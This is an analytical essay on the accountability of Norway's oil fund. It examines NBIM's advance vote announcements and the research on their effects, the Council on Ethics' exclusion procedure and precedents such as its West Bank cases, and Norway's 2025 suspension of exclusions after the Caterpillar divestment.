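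There are good reasons to doubt that the announcements caused these gains. The researchers selected proposals whose votes turned out to be close, which investors couldn't have known in advance. The effect fades when they include votes with margins of up to seven points. A bigger problem is that the reaction was strongest on the trading day before the official announcement date. The researchers suggest that NBIM may have published some votes early, but prices may also have been responding to something else in the days before a contentious meeting.

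Evidence from Korea suggests the opposite. *The Effect of Pension Fund Activism on the Stock Market* covers 46 companies at which the National Pension Service announced votes against management in 2019. Their share prices fell. Prices did not change significantly at companies where it announced its votes early but opposed nothing, so investors were probably responding to the opposition itself. The negative reaction was related to media coverage.

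The two results don't flatly contradict each other. Opposition from a large shareholder can be good news, because it shows that someone is watching the board, or bad news, because it suggests that private talks have failed or that the company has a problem others had missed. The Korean sample also covers only one season and includes votes that were not close.

Share prices have also fallen after news of the Norwegian fund's voting plans. In December 2022, the Financial Times reported that the fund planned to vote against companies that had no net zero target, overpaid their leaders or lacked diverse boards. *Stock market reactions to a sovereign wealth fund's broad-based public sustainability engagement* (Habermann and Steindl, 2025) found that 1,169 European companies in the fund's portfolio lost an average of 0.43%, or about US$40 million each, over the four days around the news. Companies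 with poor sustainability scores lost 0.65%, while those with good scores showed no significant change. The news concerned a general policy rather than a vote on a particular proposal, and other news in the same four days could have affected the result.

At most, the price studies suggest that investors pay attention to early announcements. They don't show whether the announcements are good or bad for companies. In another version of their abstract, Chiu and colleagues report no evidence that NBIM's opposition to a proposal made the outcome it wanted more likely. That is compatible with a shift of two or three points in the vote, since a shift that small would rarely change the result.

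### Does publicity change the investor's own votes?

For accountability, how other investors respond matters less than whether an investor votes differently because the public can see what it does.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues' figures for NBIM suggest little change. In their data, NBIM opposed about 3.9% of management proposals in 2019 and 2020 and 3.7% in 2021 and 2022. The share of proposals its staff reviewed rose slightly in both groups of companies. But NBIM was already publishing its votes after each meeting, so these figures could at most show the effect of publishing them sooner. The mix of proposals and companies also changed between the two periods.

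The best-known test of moving from secret to public votes came in 2003, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, required mutual funds to disclose how they voted. Labour unions and other activist investors had asked for the rule because they suspected that fund managers sided with company executives to win other business, such as running a company's pension plan. They expected publicity to make this harder.

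Cremers and Romano (2008), in *Institutional Investors and Proxy Voting*, compared 853 pairs of similar proposals at 582 companies, with one proposal in each pair from before the rule and one from after. They found no evidence that mutual funds became less supportive of management. Mutual fund support for plans that paid executives in shares or options seems to have increased.

Nobody has the funds' votes from before 2003, so Cremers and Romano had to infer them from voting results at companies where mutual funds owned more or fewer shares. They found that companies with more mutual fund owners were more likely to propose another executive share plan after the rule took effect. Executives may have proposed plans that they expected the funds to like, which would raise support even if the funds had become stricter. The version published in 2011, *Institutional Investors and Proxy Voting on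 Compensation Plans*, covers only these executive plans, so it offers little evidence about votes on directors or shareholder proposals.

Publicity could also make funds more cautious about opposing boards, because company executives can read the votes too. PLANSPONSOR, a publication about retirement plans, quoted a news release in which Ostrovsky, who studied fund voting with Matvos, said that a fund that withholds its vote from a director shows the company that it is "against" its management. The company might then deny the fund information or future business. The rule's supporters had mainly expected the fund's clients to read the votes, and most clients probably never do. The fund industry had argued as much when it opposed the rule.

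Davis and Kim (2007), in *Business ties and proxy voting by mutual funds*, also looked for the bias directly. They found that fund companies with more business ties voted with management more often overall, but were no more likely to do so at their clients than at non-clients. Funds may have adopted a friendly policy towards all executives to avoid treating clients differently. Davis and Kim also suggested that funds may have behaved better because they knew people were watching. Their data covered only votes cast after the disclosure rule, so they couldn't tell whether disclosure had removed an earlier bias.

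*Ties that Bind*, a later study with more data, suggests that some bias remained. It covers votes from 2003 to 2011 and finds that business ties to a particular firm made a fund company more likely to vote for that firm's management. The effect appeared only on shareholder proposals and was stronger when the result was close. All these votes were public, so publication alone did not prevent the conflict of interest from affecting them, though it may have reduced the effect.

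International evidence is more favourable to disclosure. *Every Vote Counts* (Li and Yoon, 2023) covers ten jurisdictions that began requiring asset managers to disclose their votes between 2013 and 2021. The chance that shareholders would defeat a management proposal doubled, rising by half a percentage point. The chance of substantial opposition rose by one percentage point, or about 36%, and more shareholders voted. Opposition increased most on proposals that Institutional Shareholder Services had advised against, which might reflect better judgment or more investors following its advice.

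Their preliminary paper measures the votes of all shareholders, so it doesn't show that the asset managers who had to disclose changed their voting. A European Union directive prompted many of the new rules, but it also expanded shareholders' votes on pay and made it easier to vote across borders. Those changes alone could have raised participation and opposition.

Li and Yoon excluded voluntary codes, so their results don't cover Japan, whose stewardship code has asked investors since 2017 to disclose their votes on each item at each company. Japan is appealing to study because many investors there had already published their vote totals, which could provide the record of earlier behaviour that Cremers and Romano lacked. But voluntary disclosure creates a selection problem, since the investors most willing to publish may also have been the most willing to oppose boards.

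There is better evidence that announcing votes affects other investors than that it changes the announcing investor's own votes, partly because the effect on other investors is easier to study. Researchers can use voting deadlines and ownership thresholds to form reasonable comparison groups, but they usually cannot see the votes an investor keeps secret.

### More influence is not more accountability

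NBIM's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, described its decision to announce all its votes five days before company AGMs as a step towards greater transparency, according to Board Agenda's *NBIM set to publish voting intentions five days before company AGMs* (2020). In the same article, Estelle Guichard, an adviser at SquareWell, pointed out that the five days would also give NBIM time to influence other investors. This had been one of NBIM's aims for years. Chief Investment Officer's *Norway Steps Up Investor Pressure* reported that an earlier plan to announce votes a day ahead was meant to put pressure on directors and other investors as well as increase transparency.

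In 2024, the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand began announcing its votes five days ahead. One reason it gave was "to maximise the potential influence of our decisions on other shareholders". Its *Update to voting procedures* cites the research on NBIM in support. BlackRock, the American asset manager, has decided against announcing its votes in advance because, as Chiu and colleagues note, it does not see influencing other investors' votes as its role.

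Other investors don't hold NBIM to account in Bovens's sense, whether they follow its votes or ignore them. A fund manager who copies NBIM's vote doesn't question NBIM or judge its answers, and one who votes the other way affects the company's director, not NBIM.

Early announcements give Norwegian citizens a chance to object before a vote, which they didn't have when NBIM published its votes only afterwards. In practice the chance is small. Before BP's meeting in April 2026, a member of the Storting would have had from Saturday to Thursday to ask a question, and NBIM has no duty to wait for one. None of the studies above measured whether citizens, journalists or members of parliament used the announcements, or whether NBIM ever changed a vote because of their response.

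Announcing votes early gives NBIM more to answer for, because other investors may follow its lead. In the example of the director's election, an owner of 1% of the votes accounted for 3.8% of them once others had followed. Disclosure meant to check the use of state power can therefore increase that power. If NBIM makes a poor judgment, or one that most Norwegians would reject, that judgment now affects other investors' votes as well as its own.

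There is a reasonable defence of announcing votes. Nobody has to follow NBIM, and a small fund that can't afford its own research may well vote better after reading NBIM's reasons. US rules can treat investors who explicitly coordinate as a "group" with its own disclosure duties, and Carter and colleagues suggest that public announcements let investors push for changes together without that burden. Still, it would be worse if NBIM looked for allies in private, because critics can at least read and respond to an announcement.

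But this defence is about openness and the quality of votes. Announcing votes before the meeting gives no one new power to question NBIM or impose consequences on it. The Storting and the Ministry of Finance have that power, and already had it when NBIM published its votes only after the meeting.

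## How did Norway's Council on Ethics reach and publish its exclusion decisions?

The Norwegian fund's fullest public explanations are for its decisions to exclude companies. Until Norway's parliament suspended the system in November 2025, the Council on Ethics investigated companies and advised Norges Bank on whether to exclude them, and both bodies published their reasons. NBIM announces its votes five days before a meeting, but the public learned about an exclusion only after the fund had sold its shares.

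### From landmines to general criteria

*Responsible Asset Management of Norway's "Oil Fund"* (Grova, 2026), a report for Norway's trade union confederation, traces the system to a series of embarrassing news reports about the fund's investments. In 2001, after news that the fund had invested in makers of anti-personnel landmines, the government set up an advisory council on international law. Similar news about cluster munitions and nuclear weapons led it to appoint a commission under the law professor Hans Petter Graver in 2002. The Storting adopted the commission's framework in 2004, and a royal decree of 19 November that year created the Council, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Council on Ethics* (2026).

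Graver's commission had to explain why an investor with a tiny stake should share the blame for what a company does. It compared the investor to someone who holds the door for a bank robber and is complicit even if the robber could have opened it alone. According to *Fra ekspertetikk til folkemoral* (Tjøtta, 2026), the commission wanted the fund to sell its shares only where this was necessary to avoid complicity in future wrongs, not to punish companies.

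The Norwegian government's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies* (2022) contain the final version of the criteria. The product-based criteria barred the fund from owning companies that produced tobacco, recreational cannabis, or certain weapons and their key components, including nuclear weapons and cluster munitions. The Council only had to establish that a company made one of these products. Under the coal rule, Norges Bank could, but did not have to, exclude a mining company or power producer that earned at least 30% of its income from thermal coal or exceeded limits on its total coal business.

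The conduct-based criteria covered human rights violations, abuses in war, some weapons sales, severe environmental damage, greenhouse gas emissions, serious financial crime and other grave breaches of ethical norms. The bank could exclude a company on these grounds if there was an "unacceptable risk" that the company contributed to or was responsible for such violations.

The guidelines did not quantify that risk. The Council considered how serious the violation was, how closely the company was connected to it and how likely it was to continue. A government committee led by another law professor, Ola Mestad, advised in 2020 that a looser connection could be enough if the violation was especially serious and foreseeable. It also said that "contribution" had its everyday meaning, so the Council did not have to show that a company was legally complicit. The Council used past conduct mainly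 as evidence of future conduct, and a company that had stopped the harmful activity would normally stay in the fund.

At first the Council advised the Ministry of Finance, which made the decisions. In 2014, finance minister Siv Jensen proposed dissolving the Council and handing the work to Norges Bank. She argued that other countries might see a ministry's exclusions as foreign policy, and that decisions belonged "at arm's length from political authorities", newsinenglish.no reported. The Storting's finance committee agreed to move the decisions but wanted to keep a separate Council, the site reported. The change took effect on 1 January 2015.

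Moving exclusion decisions from the minister to the bank made it harder for the Storting to hold the minister responsible for a particular case. Members had been able to question the minister who made a decision, but after 2015 the minister could reply that the bank had made it. The Storting could still hold the minister responsible for the system, because the ministry wrote the criteria, set the Council's budget and appointed its five members from the bank's nominees.

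### How a case moved from news report to sale

The Council on Ethics' *Selected issues*, part of its annual report for 2024, describes how it handled conduct-based cases. Together with the guidelines, it gives this sequence:

1. **Screening.** Two monitoring services searched news reports and databases for signs of trouble at companies in the portfolio. Organisations and individuals could also ask the Council to look into a company.
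2. **Selection.** The Council's secretariat, a staff of nine, made a first assessment. The Council then chose the cases in which the risk of a serious violation seemed greatest.
3. **Investigation.** The secretariat sent the company questions, spoke to experts and sometimes hired consultants, for example to examine conditions in a factory. Some companies never answered, which could count against them.
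4. **Draft.** If the Council meant to recommend exclusion or observation, it sent the company a draft to comment on. Some companies responded by changing their operations, and the Council might then watch them quietly or recommend observation instead.
5. **Recommendation.** The Council sent Norges Bank its advice with its reasons.
6. **Decision.** The bank's executive board considered the same risks and what the company was doing to reduce them. It also had to consider whether engagement would work better.
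7. **Sale.** If the board chose exclusion, the fund sold all its shares and bonds in the company, which could take several months.
8. **Publication.** The bank then announced its decision, and the Council released its recommendation at the same time.
9. **Review.** The Council checked each year whether the grounds for exclusion still applied, and excluded companies could ask for a reassessment. The Council on Ethics required them to show improvements in practice, and did not accept plans or strategies as proof.

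A company therefore had much more opportunity to respond before an exclusion than it has before NBIM votes against one of its directors. The public had less opportunity to object than it has before a vote, because it could not do so until the fund had sold its shares. The procedure includes no reason for the delay, but an early announcement could have moved the share price while the fund was still selling.

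Few cases led to a recommendation. In 2025, the Council on Ethics worked on cases involving 363 companies, contacted 76 and recommended excluding 17, according to the *Introduction* to its annual report for that year. The Council does not publish a reasoned decision for each case it closes, so outsiders can judge its recommendations much better than its decisions to drop a case.

At the end of 2025, 180 companies were excluded from the fund, 115 on the Council's advice and 65 by the bank under the coal criterion without the Council's advice. The fund was observing another 20, nine on the Council's advice and 11 over coal. The Council on Ethics' *Observation and exclusion of companies* lists the excluded companies by ground. Those excluded for severe environmental damage include POSCO, whose largest shareholder is South Korea's National Pension Service. The two state investors have taken very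 different positions on POSCO, but only Norway's has published a formal ethical judgment on the company.

### One recommendation and the cases that followed

In 2009, the Council recommended excluding the Israeli company Elbit Systems, which had supplied surveillance systems for the separation barrier in the West Bank. Grova explains that the Council relied on the International Court of Justice's 2004 advisory opinion that building the barrier in occupied territory broke international law. The Council also had to connect Elbit to that violation. Elbit had developed its equipment specially for the barrier, so it could hardly argue that a customer had put an ordinary product to an unexpected use.

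Elbit became a precedent for later cases. In 2024, the Council assessed about 65 companies with links to the West Bank, and Council on Ethics material from that year explains where it drew the line:

| Company's activity | The Council's reasoning | Grounds for exclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Building roads and settlements | Customised work by a company present in the territory | Yes |
| Running critical infrastructure in settlements | Necessary for the settlements to continue | Yes |
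| Making building materials, cars or IT equipment | Generic products over whose use the maker has little control | Generally no |
| Supplying food | International law requires that all civilians' basic needs be met | No |
| Selling tours or arranging overnight stays | No material contribution to the occupation | No |

Makers of construction machinery were a harder case. The Council asked several of them about the allegation that contractors used their machines to demolish Palestinian homes. They replied that they did not want to contribute to illegal acts but had limited influence over how people used their machines. The Council largely accepted this defence, noting that the machines last for years and often change hands, which makes it difficult to hold the manufacturer responsible for what the latest owner does. It also did not want to judge companies in Israel more strictly than companies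 linked to similar violations elsewhere. At that point it had not recommended excluding any of these manufacturers.

Because the Council published its reasoning, critics can dispute a particular step. They might accept that a bulldozer is a generic product but argue that a manufacturer should stop supplying a dealer once it knows how the machines will be used. NBIM's standard text on Exxon's plastics reporting contains no comparable reasoning to dispute. But publishing the reasoning doesn't guarantee that the rule will stay the same, and in 2025 the fund withdrew from Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery.

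### When the bank disagreed

Norges Bank usually took the Council's advice. Between 2015 and 2025, it excluded 88 companies on the Council's recommendation, placed 23 under observation and chose engagement for another ten, according to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. In 17 of these 121 decisions, the bank took a milder course than the Council had advised. It placed seven companies under observation that the Council wanted to exclude, and it chose engagement in ten cases, an option the Council was not allowed to recommend.

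When the bank agreed with the Council, its own reasons could be brief. It excluded the textile company Texwinca over the risk of human rights violations. Its executive board acknowledged that it had not independently assessed every aspect of the recommendation but was satisfied that the company met the criteria for exclusion, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Decisions to exclude companies from the Government Pension Fund Global* records. The Council's recommendation therefore had to provide most of the justification for a decision that was formally the bank's.

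When the bank disagreed with the Council's recommendation, the guidelines required it to give its reasons, and the Council still published the recommendation. Anyone who thought the bank too lenient could then compare the state advisers' case against the company with the bank's reasons for rejecting it. A member of the Storting who wanted to question one of the bank's shareholder votes would struggle to find as much material.

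NBIM's talks with Rio Tinto and South32, for which it published its objectives, appear to be one of these cases. The guidelines required the bank to report its progress each year wherever it used engagement under the ethical criteria. Readers can use these reports to check whether engagement worked, although they still have to rely on the bank's account of the talks.

### Sales without names

The fund has also sold its shares in many companies without publishing their names. These risk-based divestments are investment decisions by NBIM, which sells when it thinks a company's poor handling of social or environmental issues may reduce the company's long-term value. The fund's stake is usually small, and NBIM has concluded that dialogue and voting are unlikely to help.

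Gulf News' *Norway's $1.8 trillion fund quit 49 companies for ESG risk in 2024* reported that Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) sold 15 of the 49 over human rights, eight over corruption and five over climate risk. NBIM's *What is a risk-based divestment?* gives the equivalent figures for 2025 and explains what NBIM does and does not publish.

| | Exclusion | Risk-based divestment |
|---|---|---|
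| Who decides | Norges Bank's executive board | NBIM |
| Ground | Ethical criteria | Financial risk |
| Companies in 2024 | 14 on the Council's advice | 49 |
| Companies in 2025 | 10 on the Council's advice | 58 |
| Does the public learn the company's name? | Yes | No |
| Published reasons | A reasoned document on each company | General criteria and types of risk |

Over the two years, NBIM made 107 risk-based divestments, while the fund excluded 24 companies on the Council's advice. The two procedures overlap considerably, since a company that abuses its workers may be both unethical and a bad investment. If NBIM sells such a company because it is a bad investment, the public never learns of the ethical concern. Readers can see that a company has disappeared by comparing the fund's lists of holdings, which NBIM updates twice a year, but they cannot tell whether the cause was a risk-based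 divestment, a takeover, a change in the fund's benchmark index or an ordinary investment decision.

NBIM has made 633 of these divestment decisions since 2012 and reversed 39, and outsiders cannot check whether it treated similar companies alike. NBIM can reasonably say that fund managers don't normally justify each sale. It calculates that the sales have added about 12 billion kroner to the fund's returns over that period, which supports its claim that it sells on financial grounds but doesn't make the individual decisions easier to examine.

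In 2025, 11 companies left the fund while the Council was still investigating them. Some of these exits may have been risk-based divestments, but the public record does not show whether any were, because NBIM keeps the names secret.

### Precedent and its critics

Supporters value the Council's recommendations as a body of precedent. Grova argues that they have established an internationally recognised way of interpreting ethical criteria for investors. Grova's examples include the first divestment, in 2005, from Kerr-McGee, an American oil company working off the coast of Western Sahara, and the exclusion of Walmart in 2006 over labour and human rights abuses in its operations and supply chain. The Walmart decision showed that the criteria could apply to very large companies. On this view, published reasons let companies see what the fund expects and make it harder for the Council to treat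 similar cases differently.

Tjøtta, an economist at the University of Bergen, thinks this kind of reasoning can justify almost any exclusion. He likens the Council's method to casuistry, which settles a new moral question by comparing it with accepted cases. The French philosopher Blaise Pascal mocked the Jesuits for using it to excuse nearly any behaviour. In Tjøtta's view, the system's founding comparison has this weakness too, because the man at the door is helping with a robbery that has happened, while the fund acts on wrongs that a company is only expected to commit. He would have randomly selected citizens decide on exclusions and give no reasons.

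The West Bank cases give Tjøtta some support, because much depends on whether a product is "generic" or a contribution "material", and people could apply those words differently to the same facts. But the Council recommended excluding only two companies after its West Bank review in 2024, despite intense public pressure over Gaza, so it was evidently not using its method to justify whatever its critics demanded. And if the reasoning is bad, publishing it at least lets someone like Tjøtta point that out. A jury that gave no reasons might win more public trust, but in Bovens's terms it would not explain its conduct to anyone.

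More than half of the fund's companies are in Asia, but Asian companies made up only 29% of those the Council on Ethics assessed in 2025. The Council acknowledges that its monitoring services have difficulty covering emerging markets and that English-language news is easier to follow. A company that attracts Western journalists and campaigners is therefore probably more likely to be investigated than an equally harmful one that doesn't. This differs somewhat from a bias against large companies, since they may also do more damage. Precedent can make treatment consistent only among the companies the Council examines.

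The Council also depends heavily on what others have found. It has tried to compensate by commissioning its own investigations in industries where abuse is common but rarely makes the news, and it usually compares several companies in the same industry or country. But investigators cannot always go where conditions are worst. The Council says that journalists and campaigners in some countries face growing threats, and that political conditions have sometimes limited its own work. It has more sources than it had ten years ago, but isn't sure that the information is any better.

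ForUM, a Norwegian network of development and environmental organisations, complained in *Helhetlig gjennomgang og styrking av det etiske rammeverket for SPU* (2025) that the Council's thresholds were too high and that assessments varied. It wanted the system to react more strongly to companies involved in wars. The Council replies to such criticism in general terms, pointing out that successive governments deliberately set a high threshold.

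Once the bank had decided, the guidelines gave a company that thought the Council had made a mistake no appeal to a separate body. The company could ask for a reassessment, but the same Council would carry it out and would mostly consider whether the company had changed, rather than whether the original decision was right. Six excluded companies sought a reassessment in 2025, and the bank revoked no exclusions that year. If the Council turned a company down, it told the company why. The right to comment on a draft partly made up for the lack of an appeal, because it let a company correct errors before they harmed it. Still, a regulator that published such a serious finding about a company would usually expect another body to be able to review it.

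### Do companies change, and do other investors sell?

In theory, exclusion could hurt a company by making its capital more expensive. If enough investors refuse to hold its shares, the price has to fall until the remaining investors expect a high enough return to buy them. A share that pays 7 kroner a year forever is worth 100 kroner to investors who require a 7% return. If they start requiring 12%, it is worth about 58 kroner, and the company raises less money from each new share it sells.

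Berle, He and Ødegaard (2025) found in *The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions* that a portfolio of the companies excluded by Norway's fund earned about 5% more than expected for its risk, while companies the fund had readmitted earned no such premium. This difference would be expected if exclusion raised a company's cost of capital. But they found no evidence that the fund's own actions caused the premium. Many investors avoid tobacco and weapons companies whether or not Norway does, so the premium could have arisen without the fund's exclusions.

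Share prices at the time of exclusion also fit the theory badly. A required return five points higher should cause a large fall in the share price, as in the example above. *The expected returns of ESG excluded stocks* (Berle, He and Ødegaard, 2024), an earlier version of the research, found that share prices rose while the fund was selling.

Announcing an exclusion seems to reduce a company's market value, at least briefly. Atta-Darkua (2017), in *Corporate Ethical Behaviours and Equity Value*, found that companies lost an average of US$65 million in market value around the day the exclusion became public, but that the loss reversed within two weeks. Atta-Darkua's later thesis, *Three Essays in Asset Management*, also found that prices fell, but they did not recover in the short term. The evidence that prices fall is therefore stronger than the evidence on how long the fall lasts. Since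 the fund finishes selling before it announces an exclusion, the fall must come from other investors reacting to the news or to something else that happened at the same time.

Some of those investors sell too. The 2017 study found that ownership of excluded companies shifted away from pension funds and endowments, and the thesis found that product-based exclusions led some ethically minded investors to divest. Storebrand Asset Management's *Sustainable Investment Review* describes many investors as following the Council's recommendations closely. It is a marketing publication, but its claim is consistent with the ownership data. However, the investors who buy these shares may care less about the company's conduct than the sellers did.

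Evidence that excluded companies reform is weaker. Berle and colleagues found that only 14% of them changed their operations enough for the fund to readmit them. Even that figure may overstate the effect of exclusion, because a company might have sold a mine or closed a factory for commercial reasons. The Council's records show that the bank revoked 20 exclusions between 2015 and 2025, but not what those companies would have done if the fund had kept its shares.

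On the other hand, the 14% may be low because of which companies end up on the list. A tobacco company could return only by giving up tobacco. In conduct-based cases, the Council first talks to the company, and Berle, Jørgensen and Ødegaard (2025) call the companies it still recommends excluding the "worst offenders". Companies willing to change may have done so earlier. The Council wrote in the *Introduction* to its 2024 annual report that some of the companies it contacted took steps to avoid exclusion.

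If so, the threat of publication may achieve more than publication. Researchers could test this by comparing companies that received a draft recommendation with similar companies that did not, but they would need the Council's private files. The Council may close a case without publishing its draft if the company reforms in time, so the public record leaves out many of the companies that reformed.

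## Why did Norway suspend exclusions in 2025, and what may replace them?

Norway stopped all new exclusions on 7 November 2025, less than eleven weeks after the fund announced it was divesting from Caterpillar, an American maker of construction machinery. The government feared that the same reasoning would soon apply to some of the world's largest technology companies. A committee then spent almost a year reviewing the rules. In October 2026 it proposed bringing exclusions back but giving the Council on Ethics less say in them.

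### From jet engines to bulldozers

In August 2025, the newspaper Aftenposten reported that the fund had invested in Bet Shemesh Engines, an Israeli company that serviced warplanes used in Gaza. The fund had first bought shares in the company in 2023. The Council acknowledged that it should have considered whether to assess the company, according to The New Arab's *Norway wealth fund acknowledges failings over Israeli investment*. The Council's published recommendations could not have alerted anyone, because they covered only companies it had already investigated.

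At the end of 2024, the fund held shares worth nearly US$2 billion in 65 Israeli companies. These holdings were only about 0.1% of the fund, but they became news during a general election campaign. Wergeland and Lydersen (2026), in *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*, describe them as one of the campaign's major issues. Kirsti Bergstø, who leads the Socialist Left Party, promised not to negotiate a budget with the governing Labour Party until the fund had divested from a number of companies. The leader of the Red Party, further to the left, demanded an extraordinary meeting of the Storting.

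On 25 August, after a rushed process, the fund announced that it had pulled out of five Israeli companies and Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israeli forces had used to demolish homes in Gaza. The US State Department said it was "very concerned" about the Caterpillar decision, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026).

The decision departed from the position the Council had taken only a year earlier, in 2024, when it largely accepted that makers of construction machinery could not control what buyers did with their products. The change is defensible, since a manufacturer that knows how an army is using its machines has a weaker excuse for continuing to supply them. But if supplying bulldozers could count as contributing to abuses in war, supplying other general-purpose products might too, and some of the companies that make them are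 very large.

Tollersrud (2026), in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, reports that Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, saw an imminent danger that the argument used against Caterpillar would lead the fund to sell its shares in a large American technology company. The companies at issue were Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. Stoltenberg said that selling some of the world's biggest companies would conflict with the fund's purpose as a broad global index fund, which holds a small piece of nearly everything. These holdings were also far larger than the Israeli ones. In mid-2026, the fund's stake in Nvidia alone was worth about thirty times as much as its whole Israeli portfolio had been at the end of 2024.

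Norges Bank did not have to follow the Council's advice and had sometimes chosen a milder measure, as it could have done with a technology company. But it would have had to publish its reasons, and the Council would have published its recommendation, so anyone could have read the state's own advisers' ethical case against Microsoft or Amazon. Stoltenberg gave the possible sale as the reason for the suspension, but the suspension also prevented this awkward publication.

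### Twelve days from speech to vote

Stoltenberg told the Storting on 23 October 2025 that the ethical framework needed a review. On 4 November, the Storting asked the government to carry one out and to suspend exclusions until a new framework was in place. Three days later, the Ministry of Finance issued temporary guidelines and the government appointed a nine-member committee chaired by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank.

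The Conservatives, the Progress Party, the Christian Democrats and the Centre Party voted for the Labour government's proposal, after what Teknisk Ukeblad calls a very quick process. Labour's usual partners on the left objected strongly. Bergstø, who had seen the fund sell its shares in several Israeli companies before the election, called Labour's conduct "a betrayal".

The original framework took about two years, from the appointment of Graver's commission to the Storting's decision. In 2025, the vote came twelve days after the minister's speech, and the expert review followed the suspension.

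Campaigners had also asked for a review. ForUM wrote to the Labour Party on 13 October, ten days before the speech, that the system was poorly suited to crises and wars. But it wanted stronger rules, and the Storting met only part of that request. The resolution called for more care and faster reactions when conditions in a country change suddenly, for example because of war, but it also suspended exclusions, the fund's most visible way of reacting. Exclusion was never quick, however, whereas NBIM can sell on financial grounds at any time.

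### What stopped and what continued

The Ministry of Finance explained the temporary rules to the Council and the bank in a letter, Finansdepartementet's *Midlertidige endringer av det etiske rammeverket mv. for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2025). Three things stopped:

- The Council no longer recommends that the bank exclude companies or place them under observation.
- Norges Bank no longer makes either kind of decision.
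- The Council no longer sends companies draft recommendations, because it has none to send.

The rest of the work continued:

- The Council still monitors the fund's companies, using the same product and conduct criteria as before, and may still contact them.
- It tells Norges Bank about companies that may need attention.
- The bank decides whether to respond through engagement, voting or an ordinary sale within its investment mandate.
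- The bank must make sure that the fund's investments do not breach Norway's obligations under international law. The ministry considers the risk low but does not rule it out, and expects the bank to take advice in doubtful cases and sell if necessary.

The fund also kept its existing exclusions. The Council can still recommend that the bank revoke an old decision, according to *Etisk forvaltning av oljefondet*, the Norwegian version of Grova's report for the trade union confederation LO. Companies can therefore be removed from the exclusion list during the suspension, but none can be added.

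Suppose the Council finds good evidence that a clothing company relies on forced labour. Before November 2025, it could recommend exclusion, and if the bank agreed, the public would eventually see the company's name, the evidence and the reasoning. Under the temporary rules, the Council gives the same information to the bank. If NBIM then sells on financial grounds, it normally does not publish the company's name. If it votes against a director, it publishes the vote on its website, but the published reason need not mention the Council. If it does nothing, outsiders cannot know that the Council was worried. The public would therefore find it hard to tell whether the fund was treating the company much as before or much more leniently.

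The company also loses its right to see and correct the case against it, even though the Council's information may still lead to a sale.

The Storting can still question the people in charge. Its finance committee invited Stoltenberg, central bank governor Ida Wolden Bache and NBIM's chief executive Nicolai Tangen to an open hearing on 5 May 2026 (Stortinget, 2026). But its members no longer receive new recommendations on individual companies that they could ask about.

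The United Nations working group on business and human rights also raised questions about the fund's ethical management in a letter to Norway's foreign minister on 18 March 2026. Stoltenberg replied five days later, explaining that he was the minister responsible for the framework. The Ministry of Finance published his letter as *UN Working Group on the issue of human rights and transnational corporations* (2026). The working group can ask for an explanation and publicly criticise the answer, but it has no power over the fund.

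### The case for the suspension

The government made its fullest case in the committee's mandate, Regjeringen's *Vedlegg II til kongelig resolusjon 7. november 2025* (2025). The fund's returns now finance more than a quarter of the state budget, and the guidelines set no limit on the number or size of companies the fund could exclude. Excluding the world's largest companies would make the fund less diversified and give Norway a worse trade-off between risk and return. Since the fund's first ethical duty is to provide for future generations as well as the present one, the government could present this as an ethical problem as well as a financial one.

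The government's argument about supply chains is also serious. A large technology company may sell the same software to schools, hospitals and armies, and its suppliers may be in many countries. The government thought the Council's criteria had become hard to apply to such companies. Stoltenberg said in the Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) that it was increasingly difficult to determine what counts as contributing to serious violations. The government asked the committee to distinguish more clearly between products developed for a particular use and products with many possible uses. The Council had drawn a similar distinction in its West Bank cases, before the fund excluded Caterpillar.

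The security argument concerns nuclear weapons. Norway buys and maintains fighter jets and frigates under long-term agreements with companies that its own fund is barred from owning because they also help produce nuclear weapons. Norway also belongs to NATO, whose deterrence rests on those weapons. Stoltenberg calls this a paradox, and it is at least uncomfortable. But Graver's commission discussed this problem in 2003, so it can't explain why the exclusions had to stop within two weeks in 2025. The possible recommendation on a technology company explains the hurry much better.

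The government also had not settled how much large exclusions would cost, which was one of the questions it gave the committee. A cautious minister might still prefer to suspend exclusions before working out the cost, because buying back a large stake is expensive and a published finding is hard to retract. Another option was to suspend only cases involving very large companies and continue with ordinary ones, such as forced labour or river pollution, but the Storting's resolution did not distinguish between them.

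In February 2026, Bache said that some of the practices that make Norwegians trust the fund might also damage its standing and limit its opportunities in other countries, and that Norway had to be willing to discuss this. Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* connects these remarks to the risk of retaliation against Norway and notes that more than half of the fund's investments are in the United States. The Norwegian government likewise warned in its white paper *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) that other countries might see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy and react accordingly.

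### The case against it

Cecilie Hellestveit resigned from the Council after the government had in effect sidelined it. In August 2026, *Mener Etikkrådet har blitt tannløst* (Gjerde and Andreassen, 2026) reported her view that Norway had lost power as a driver of ethical investment. In October, she defended what she called the open ethical model and described twenty years of practice as a great success.

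According to the government's own mandate, many other investors followed the fund's decisions and the Council's recommendations, which gives this argument some support. If so, a private referral to Norges Bank can't replace a published exclusion, even if NBIM quietly sells the same shares, because other investors can't follow a decision they never hear about. It is less clear how much this influence achieved, since the studies of excluded companies found little proof that they reformed.

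LO called the change the most extensive reorganisation of the ethical framework since 2004. It reported warnings from former Council leaders, academics and civil society groups that the fund would become more political and less open, with weaker independent assessments. Openness has already declined, because new recommendations stopped appearing. The warning about politics is harder to assess. The Storting is entitled to change the rules of a public fund, and a change made by elected politicians isn't improper merely because it is political. The critics' stronger point is that the government intervened when it expected the rules to produce a particular result it disliked.

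Bjørnar Moxnes of the Red Party complained that the fund's Israeli shares had grown twice as much as the rest of the fund in the first half of 2026, while the Council could not recommend any sales. This is weak evidence against the suspension. Wergeland and Lydersen explain that the increase came from rising share prices, and that the fund held shares in fewer Israeli companies than in the summer of 2025.

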